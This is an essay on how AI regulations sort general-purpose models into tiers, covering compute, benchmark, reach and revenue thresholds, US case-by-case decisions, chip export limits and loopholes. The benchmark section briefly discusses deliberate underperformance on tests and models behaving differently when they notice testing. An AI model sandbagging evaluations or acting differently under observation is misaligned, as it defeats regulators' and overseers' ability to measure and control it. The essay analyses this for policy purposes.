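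The Act already lets the Commission change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The text as amended in July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, still sets it at 10^25.

The procedure for contesting the presumption also allows some adjustment, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice and considers how far it exceeds the threshold. A provider with a new model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a much better argument in 2026 than in 2023, when GPT-4 was released with about that much training compute. This keeps the fixed threshold from becoming too unfair, but the provider has to prepare a case and the Commission has to review it.

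### An index of test scores

The Act's legal test for the upper tier is capability, so a regulator could measure capability directly. In another study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose doing this by combining results from existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

1. The regulator collects many models' scores on varied benchmarks. The suggestions include GPQA-diamond, with difficult science questions, MATH-level-5, with hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval, with short programming tasks.
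2. A statistical method called *principal components analysis* finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a single sum can capture much of the difference between them.
3. The regulator chooses a reference model, and its results set the threshold. Choosing it is a legal and political decision, because the statistics can't tell anyone how much ability is too much.

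A simplified example uses four tests with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. A reference model that scores 70, 50, 60 and 90 has an index of 63. A new model that scores 75, 60, 55 and 92 has an index of 66.2 and goes into the upper tier, even though it did worse on the third test.

An index like this measures what a model can do, however its developer achieved it, so it would catch an efficient model that the compute threshold misses. But it can be applied only later, once there is a model to test. The developer would learn only near the end of training that its model belonged in the upper tier, too late for duties such as protecting the model from theft during training.

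A developer can also lower a model's score on purpose. If the new model in the example got 11 more questions in every 100 wrong on the first test, its index would fall to 62.9 and it would leave the tier with its abilities intact. Unlike cutting compute, this would not require the developer to give up anything of value. Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal includes measures against deliberate underperformance. Developers have some reason to avoid it, because they advertise high scores to customers. A company that published one score for buyers and reported a lower one to the regulator would create evidence against itself, as Tesla did when it described its software in two ways.

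Models that notice they are being tested may behave differently during the test, which makes scores less reliable as a legal trigger.

A benchmark also stops separating models once nearly all of them solve it, and its weight in the index then means little. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want to update the method every six months and have a group of experts choose the benchmarks. Each update could change a model's category even if the model stayed the same.

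The suggested tests measure general ability in science, mathematics and programming. A model that does well on them is probably more useful to someone planning a cyberattack, but the tests don't measure that directly. A regulator worried about a particular danger would learn more from a test of that danger, as Bommasani and colleagues advised for California.

### Counting users

A model can also matter because many people use it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define *reach* as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They are mainly concerned with bias. In an invented example, a chat assistant might argue slightly against AI regulation whenever someone raised the subject. If that changed the mind of one user in 200, it would affect 10 people among 2,000 users and 100,000 among 20 million. The model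 wouldn't need to be among the most advanced to have this effect.

The Act already makes reach one of the criteria the Commission considers when designating a model. It presumes that a model available to 10,000 registered business users has a high impact on the EU market. That is an average of about 370 business users per member state, a low bar for a popular model. But reaching this number does not automatically put a model in the upper tier, because the Commission also considers other criteria.

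Röttger and colleagues would have larger providers report their monthly user numbers to the regulator. Most providers already collect these figures for their own apps. Counting is harder when a provider sells access to firms that build the model into their own products, because the provider may not know how many people use those products. There are also no user numbers before a model is released.

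The legal basis for counting reach is uncertain as well. Under one recital, a model should count as a systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact because of its reach. The definition in the Act's articles ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and treats reach as one way the harm spreads. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the Commission could take reach into account. A provider of a widely used but mediocre model would probably rely on the definition, since recitals have less legal force than articles.

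The upper tier's duties may not suit widely used models either. Röttger and colleagues accept that a model's wide reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, though they think it is almost certainly causing milder harms already. The upper-tier duties include protecting a model from theft and looking for extreme misuse, which would do little about a slight political bias in everyday answers. If popular models need different duties from very capable ones, there is a stronger case for giving them a separate category than for adding them to the upper tier.

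### Perplexity as a threshold

A regulator could also set the threshold by how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pre-training. The standard measure is *perplexity*.

To calculate it, the tester takes a passage, notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and combines them:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the four tokens in a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1.

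The measure has some advantages over a benchmark index. Pre-training directly improves it, and it changes smoothly as models get better. Any fresh text can serve as a test, so nobody has to write new questions when the old ones become too easy. Those 231 language models improved on this measure with more compute, so it measures the result of training, while the Act's threshold measures an input.

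Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because a model can become much better at reasoning or carrying out tasks without predicting ordinary text any better. A developer could also make a model look less capable by making its probabilities slightly less confident, which would usually raise its perplexity without changing which token it ranks first.

A perplexity threshold would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a pre-trained model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. If later training stages can improve a model's reasoning at little cost, as the Joint Research Centre study suggests, a developer close to the threshold could stop adding to pre-training and use its chips for those stages instead. Its model would become more capable with little change in perplexity. The AI Act's compute threshold is less vulnerable to this because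 it counts the operations used for reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

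## Laws that draw the line around developers or single models

Thresholds for compute, test scores or perplexity classify models regardless of who made them. California and New York also consider the revenue of the company that trained the model. In 2026 the US federal government also began making decisions about individual models.

| Law or proposal | What it sorts | What brings heavier duties | Status in early December 2026 |
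|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, then revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers | The same two tests | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Single models | Results on a classified test of cyber abilities | Signed in June 2026, framework not public |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Developers | The developer's size | Bill |
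| MONITOR Act (US) | Single models | Releasing an advanced model | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Developers and their models | Developing frontier AI | Discussion draft |
| China's draft export controls | Technologies | Being on a list of 23 | Draft |

### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed the bill whose threshold combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. The new law keeps the compute figure but replaces the training cost with the company's revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for its upper tier. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a *frontier developer*.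 A frontier developer is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The Act uses the same two tests, according to *New York Joins California*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
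|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | The same, plus summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The same |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally | No | Usually every three months |
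| File a statement of ownership and share the regulator's costs | No | New York only |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

Both laws deal with *catastrophic risk*, the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A risk counts only if the model would contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

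The last row of the table matters most for the size of the notch. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but neither Act lets the state fine it for doing so. Crossing $500 million therefore adds duties and makes the existing ones enforceable. Californian whistleblowers are a partial exception, since they can sue a frontier developer of any size that retaliates against them.

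Revenue is easy to look up, and a company knows by January which tier it will be in for the year. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion but sells nothing stays in the lower tier, however dangerous its model. A company whose revenue jumps from $400 million to $4 billion in one year also stays there until the year ends.

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report the California legislature cites in SB 53, had advised against using general measures of company size. SB 53 covers only companies that train a frontier model, which resolves their worry about huge firms in other industries, but not their worry about AI companies that look small on paper. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

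The first version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would have covered more models. The New York State Senate's bill text included models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, if the compute for the small model cost more than $5 million. The Senate's text of the final act has no such clause. A distilled model can keep much of the larger model's ability with far less than 10^26 operations, so it can now fall outside the definition. The amendment also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

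In exchange, developers got the same definitions in both states, so they have to work out their status only once. The definitions may not keep matching, because California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to them every year, starting by January 2027. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services starts its yearly recommendations in 2028. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, expects legal definitions of frontier models to diverge and wants a federal body to develop a definition that changes with AI's capabilities.

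California's review sensibly requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are close to those that Bommasani and colleagues proposed. They also advised legislators to be ready to update a threshold, and to replace the measure behind it when that measure stops working. In California only the legislature can do either, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself.

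### The argument for regulating developers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, want to go further than California. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to a company based on the company's own characteristics and cover all of its risky activities. For example, the law could apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI.

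They argue in part that compute is getting harder to define. They ask whether a developer should count failed training runs, and what happens if models keep learning after release. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a new model with little compute, legislators would have to decide whether the new model is covered because of its origin. States could answer such questions differently, and developers would have reason to prefer the answers that keep their models below the threshold.

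Defining the category by dangerous abilities would avoid the problem with using compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would further discourage companies from looking for those abilities. If a company takes on heavy duties only when it finds that its model can deceive people, it has a reason not to look. This would be a serious mistake, because the public relies on these companies for most of what it knows about such abilities.

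They also describe risks that no rule about models would catch.

- A developer guards a valuable training method badly, and a foreign government steals it.
- An employee sabotages the systems that a developer uses to monitor its own AI.
- Hundreds of small models work together as a team, and each one is below the threshold.
- A very capable model that knows nothing about pathogens works with a weaker one that does.

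*Frontier AI Auditing*, to which both men contributed, similarly recommends that auditors examine whole companies, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

Their main analogy is with banks and medicines. American law regulates drugs one by one, because a drug takes years to develop and does not change after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because their products change constantly and a failure in a bank's internal processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. AI developers seem more like banks, because they update their models often. Under a company-wide duty to disclose major new abilities at regular intervals, no one has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

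SB 53 follows only part of this advice. It applies to developers, but a large developer's framework and published reports have to cover only its frontier models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26. SB 53 would let a developer leave a model like that out of its framework, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme would require the developer to consider it with everything else.

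#### Small firms with dangerous models

The strongest objection to a spending threshold is that a small company can make a dangerous model. Anthropic put the cost of training Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, which suggests that a company could build a model like it while spending far less than $1 billion, although staff and failed experiments add a lot to that. A spending threshold also gets worse at catching dangerous models as the cost of a given ability falls, just as a compute threshold does.

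Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They argue that if dangerous abilities spread widely, regulating the largest developers will still be necessary but may not be enough. They also argue that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and would probably not work unless other countries cooperated. They would spend more on protecting critical infrastructure, partly using frontier models.

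The proposal works only while the most dangerous abilities appear first in the models of a few rich companies and those companies keep control of them. If a company publishes a model's parameters, thousands of people can run and change it, and duties on the original developer do little to control what those people do with it.

#### Large firms with harmless models

The opposite complaint is that the law would burden big companies whose models are harmless. The sample definition reduces this problem by covering only work towards models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it should exclude a carmaker that spends billions on driving software. But a company that spends $1 billion on mediocre chatbots could still face the full duties.

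Wrongly including a harmless large developer would cost it fairly little. A hypothetical $10 million compliance programme would be 1% of the company's annual research spending, though the same programme would ruin many of the German start-ups that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. A developer threshold that missed a dangerous small firm could lead to much greater harm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider companies that split their research among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Banking and labour law already treat businesses under common control as one, and SB 53 does the same by adding up the revenue of affiliates. With only five to ten American companies at the frontier, such a split would be easy to notice.

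These laws are harder to defend as equal treatment. Two companies can release equally capable models and have different duties because one earns more. That is reasonable if the duties concern the company's security and internal controls, which matter more when many people depend on it. It is much less reasonable if the duty is to test a model for help with biological weapons, because the harm to victims doesn't depend on the developer's revenue.

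A proposal on Lawfare would regulate developers through an industry body whose rules would be legally binding on every frontier developer, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court. The body could rewrite its categories faster than a legislature could. The usual worry is that the companies would control the body, and the proposal relies on the design of the body's governance to prevent that.

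### Tiers that developers write themselves

Leading AI companies already sort their own models into tiers. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework required safeguards before release for models that reached "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, and also during development for models that reached the next level, "Critical". Because these tiers are based on what a model can do, in principle they match its risk better than tiers based on compute or revenue.

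SB 53 gives legal force to capability tiers that developers define themselves. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for those abilities, and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. It must follow the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. New York's law works the same way.

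In effect, the regulated company draws the boundary of this legal category and can change it. If a developer's new model is about to reach a level that requires expensive security, the developer can redesign the model or rewrite the definition of the level. The law requires the developer to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. Companies that promise more are also more likely to break a promise, so the penalty falls most heavily on those with more ambitious frameworks.

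The campaign group ARI says that, within two years, the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises, and that no American law or proposal requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risk. ARI is campaigning for binding federal rules, but the text of SB 53 supports its claim about the law. The maximum penalty for a violation is also small, at 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million and far less for the biggest ones.

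The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models also lets developers define tiers. Signatories with upper-tier models must set risk tiers based on their models' capabilities and decide what level of risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that follows the code can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Unlike California's law, the Act itself requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk, whatever they write in their frameworks. The Commission can therefore object that a framework is too weak, while California can act only if the developer fails to publish a compliant one, misleads people about it, or doesn't follow it.

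Developers can predict their duties better under this approach than under any other, because they write the duties themselves. Outsiders can't easily compare two companies, because each defines and measures its levels differently. The evidence so far suggests that these frameworks work better as a source of information than as a limit on what companies do. Publishing them lets a regulator see several ways of drawing a capability line before choosing one, which is useful while nobody agrees on the right tests.

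### American decisions on single models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Section 3 instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a framework through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for it. As Conner (2026) explains in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, developers would voluntarily give the government access to qualifying models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

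Events moved quickly after that.

1. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit who may receive American technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called it a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5.
2. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.
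3. On 1 July Anthropic's models returned, 19 days after their withdrawal.
4. In mid-July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration now dictated which companies could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users of their strongest models themselves, as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports.
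5. In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

#### Voluntary or licensed

The government says this is not licensing. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases, and the text of the June order supports that claim. No statute requires a developer to ask permission.

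Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, similarly describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, also argues that the order created involuntary approval before release.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a request is voluntary when the government has another way to get what it wants. By the time OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it had seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two products. Nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, and two cases in two weeks are a small sample. But a company planning a release in late June had good reason to treat the government's request as a condition of release, so Conner's description seems more accurate for the largest developers.

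#### What is wrong with deciding case by case

In principle, a decision on a single model can fit the risk better than any threshold, because officials can test the finished model and consider who will use it and what defences exist, instead of relying on a proxy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But the article calls the June action the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release.

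The method has been hard to predict. A developer can estimate its compute before training and knows last year's revenue, but it can't prepare for a classified benchmark, and Conner points out that it isn't even clear which models the framework covers. A secret rule loses a rule's main advantage over a standard, which is that people can look it up in advance. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a shadow AI policy that shapes the industry through individual interventions and creates major uncertainty. RANE, a risk consultancy, expects it to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

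It is also hard to tell whether the government treats companies equally. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic for almost a year over safeguards the company wanted on military uses of Claude, and a commentator on Transformer's site suspected that the action was meant to hurt the company. As Lee (2026) points out in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the restriction on GPT-5.6 weakens that suspicion because Anthropic was not the only target. Still, Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using, while OpenAI only had to narrow a launch. Security may explain the difference, but outsiders can't check without published criteria or reasons.

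These faults come more from secrecy and haste than from judging models one at a time. The European Commission can also place a single model in its upper tier, but it has to apply criteria listed in the Act. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that American officials could keep their tests classified but add a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks that the June order already contains the basis of a workable system and that its weakness is that it is voluntary. Making it mandatory would at least require defining whom it covers.

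### Proposals in Congress and in China

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would replace this arrangement or add to it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements would vary with the developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors wanted one set of national standards to replace differing state laws.

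"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes the two other proposals and a revised version of that bill from Representative Lori Trahan, one of its original cosponsors. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they draw the line in different places.

- The revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
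- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so its main line would lie between single models.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act is the closest to what the government did in June, but Congress would have authorised it. Requiring approval before release would also be fairer to developers than ordering them to withdraw a product after customers have built on it. The Act has the same drawback as sorting in the earlier worked example, because the regulator would have to examine every advanced model, including the harmless ones. The SAFE AI Act suits the risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about, because an evaluator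 inside the company can see how it guards its secrets and uses its unreleased models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current rate of progress.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. A developer could therefore be a large frontier developer in California and New York but fall into a different federal category. If Congress used the states' tests of 10^26 operations and $500 million, it would save companies some legal work but repeat those tests' weaknesses nationwide.

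China's commerce ministry has proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft of 16 October 2026 covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

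The same Chinese model could thus need a licence if its developer installs it on a customer's servers in Singapore, but none if the customer uses it over the internet from servers in China. That makes sense if the aim is to keep the technology in the country, because someone who uses a model through a website never receives its parameters. It would do little against misuse, one of the ministry's stated aims, because a criminal can misuse a model through a website too. In June the American government instead restricted foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, because it was worried about what people could do with the model.

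## How AI products and models have been fitted around legal limits

The clearest example of a company designing products around an AI rule comes from American export controls on AI chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has twice built versions for China that fell just outside the limits in force, and the government later restricted both. There is much less evidence of this for AI models. Most of it describes methods that could keep a model under a compute threshold, with no proof that anyone has used them for that purpose.

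### Chips built for the Chinese market

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that reached two limits at once. One was a speed score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. The other was a data rate between chips of 600 gigabytes a second. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, and chips that exchange data slowly spend part of their time waiting for data.

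Because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering the data rate alone. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with the data rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

| Chip | Speed score | Data rate between chips (GB per second) | Licence needed under the 2022 limits | Licence needed under the 2023 limits |
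|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia slowed the links on its H800 chips but sold the same chips with faster links elsewhere, so the export rule is the only plausible reason for the change. It did little to hold back Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s and designed its software to compensate for the slower links.

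In October 2023 the department dropped the data rate from the test, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this limit, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones. A chip scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 stayed free of controls if its density was below 3.2. For a chip scoring between 2,400 and 4,800, the density had to be below 1.6, which is very hard for a modern chip to achieve.

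Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance of 2,368, which was 1.3% under the 2,400 threshold. Its performance density was about 2.9, based on an area of 814 square millimetres. The rules no longer limited the data rate between chips, so Nvidia restored it to 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100.

The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's speed score, so the 2023 limits forced a much larger cut in performance than the 2022 limits had. This made the H20 poor at training large models, but it still did well at answering users, because the speed of answering depends heavily on how fast a chip reads its memory. Whether the H20 was compliance or boundary-gaming therefore depends on whether the government wanted to slow China's training of AI or its use of AI.

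In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit, she would restrict it the next day. The government did not restrict Nvidia's H20, one such chip, until April 2025, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on unsold chips and orders. Three months later the administration reversed its decision (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

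### Licences, subsidiaries and rented chips

In January 2026 the department went further and opened the way to sales of the H200, which scores about the same as the H100. Until then officials had presumed they would refuse a licence for such a chip, but now they would judge applications case by case for chips scoring below 21,000. Within nine months the government had gone from stopping sales of the H20 to considering sales of a chip nearly seven times as fast, so the limits did not track a fixed level of danger.

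By 11 May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, out of more than 3.4 million requested in 21 applications, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia said that the review took more than half a year. In July an official told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China was also limiting purchases through its own import licences. In November Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China despite its approvals.

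A Chinese company could buy or rent chips abroad instead of importing them. On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department confirmed that sales to a foreign subsidiary need a licence if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), officials dispute whether the rules ever had a gap.

Renting computing power abroad is a clearer example of working around legal limits. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its controls to remote access. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,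 Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements.

The remote-access rule works only if a data centre can find out who is behind each customer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls assume someone can check how buyers use a chip after the sale and can stop them from combining weaker chips. The controls provide no way to do either. By speed score, about seven H20s equal one H100.

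### Four ways to keep a model under a compute threshold

A model's compute depends on what the law counts, so a developer may be able to stay under a threshold without weakening the model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to do this and proposes a correction for each. They wrote it while the US executive order that set a 10^26 threshold was still in force.

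| Method | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed correction | Treatment under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | None, but a law may not count it | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original compute | The provider counts it |
| Reuse of an existing model | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if the old one is above the threshold, or use a threshold 10 times lower | The provider need not count the teacher's training |
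| Expansion of a smaller model | 20% to 76% | Use a threshold two to five times lower | The provider counts both stages, but the threshold stays the same |
| More compute at use | About 100 times | Convert the extra compute and add it | The provider does not count it |

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. If the law counts only the original training, a developer can stop just below the threshold and call the rest of the training fine-tuning. The American order did not settle whether fine-tuning counts toward the threshold. The Californian bill vetoed in 2024 would have counted it only if the original model was already above 10^26. SB 53 closes that gap by counting the developer's later training from the start.

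Pistillo and Villalobos do not want to count every small adjustment to a model, because fine-tuning normally uses less than 1% of the original compute and Hugging Face lists more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They look for the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model. A model's prediction error varies by about 1% by chance, so an improvement has to be about 2% to be convincing. Under the scaling law they use, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% improvement requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute. That is a 14.4% increase, which they round up to 15%.

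This figure describes general ability. The small model that improved sharply at mathematics with about 2% more compute would fall far below it, and so would training that teaches a model one dangerous skill.

*Reuse* includes distillation, in which a large "teacher" model is used to train a small "student". Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute saving at up to tenfold, partly because some students are a tenth of their teacher's size. But a smaller student may be less capable than its teacher. In the comparison they present of equally good models, the best distilled ones needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. A threshold lowered tenfold could therefore cover many weak models.

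Their other correction, covering a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, avoids this problem for weak teachers but needs information about the teacher. In the EU, the teacher's training does not count towards the student's total, so a developer could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it off the market, and sell only a student trained with 5 × 10^24. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes essential for a product sold to others. That might cover an unreleased teacher, but the guidelines don't mention the case.

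In *expansion*, a developer copies a small model's parameters into part of a larger one and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from nothing. If a model would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch and expansion saves half, the developer needs 8 × 10^24 and stays under the EU's threshold. Counting the compute from both stages would not put the model over the threshold, because expansion lowers the total. Only a lower threshold for expanded models would cover such a model, and the right reduction depends on which of several techniques the developer used.

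The last method is to use more compute on each request, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer used 10^14 instead, Pistillo and Villalobos would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26.

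It would be difficult to write a law that counts compute at use. The same model can use a thousand times more compute for one customer than for another, and customers can generate repeated answers themselves. Extra compute also makes every answer more expensive, so Pistillo and Villalobos accept that it may be an uneconomic way to avoid a rule. In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari found that the EU's threshold still did not address compute at use, and neither had the rescinded American one.

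### Efficiency or avoidance

Pistillo and Villalobos present these methods as potential loopholes and do not identify any developer that used one to avoid a rule. Developers have strong commercial reasons to use them regardless of the law. Reuse and expansion save money, fine-tuning makes a product better at what customers want, and extra compute when the model is used improves answers to hard questions. Inflection-2.5, which may have fallen below the EU's threshold while outperforming its predecessor, came out in March 2024, more than a year before the upper-tier duties applied, so cost is a much more likely explanation for its level of training compute than the law.

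An investigator could compare the chips Nvidia made for China with the versions it sold elsewhere. AI developers usually release the same model everywhere, so there is rarely an unmodified version to compare. They also report their own compute, and according to Ansari's study of hardware, the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking such figures. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that developers have not fitted models around legal limits.

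AI developers probably gain less than chipmakers do by staying under a legal limit, though. Nvidia could lose a sale altogether if a chip exceeds the export limit, whereas a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can still sell it after meeting testing and reporting requirements. For a developer that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training, meeting those requirements may cost less than releasing a weaker product.

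### When a modified model becomes a new one

In the EU, a provider's compute adds up across its own later versions of a model, but a different firm that modifies the model starts from zero. To address this, the European Commission normally treats a firm as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute on the modification.

A developer's secrecy about its training compute can change whether another firm that modifies its model is legally a provider. Suppose a firm uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify an upper-tier model that was originally trained with 3 × 10^25. The modification used less than a third of the original compute, so the firm does not become a provider. If the developer keeps its figure secret and the firm can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the upper-tier threshold of 10^25, which is about 3.3 × 10^24,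 and the same modification makes the firm a provider.

Anyone who becomes the provider of an upper-tier model by modifying it takes on the upper-tier duties and must notify the Commission. For other general-purpose models, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about 1.9 million chip-hours to perform 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost around $3.7 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses only modify existing models and should not carry all the duties for a small change.

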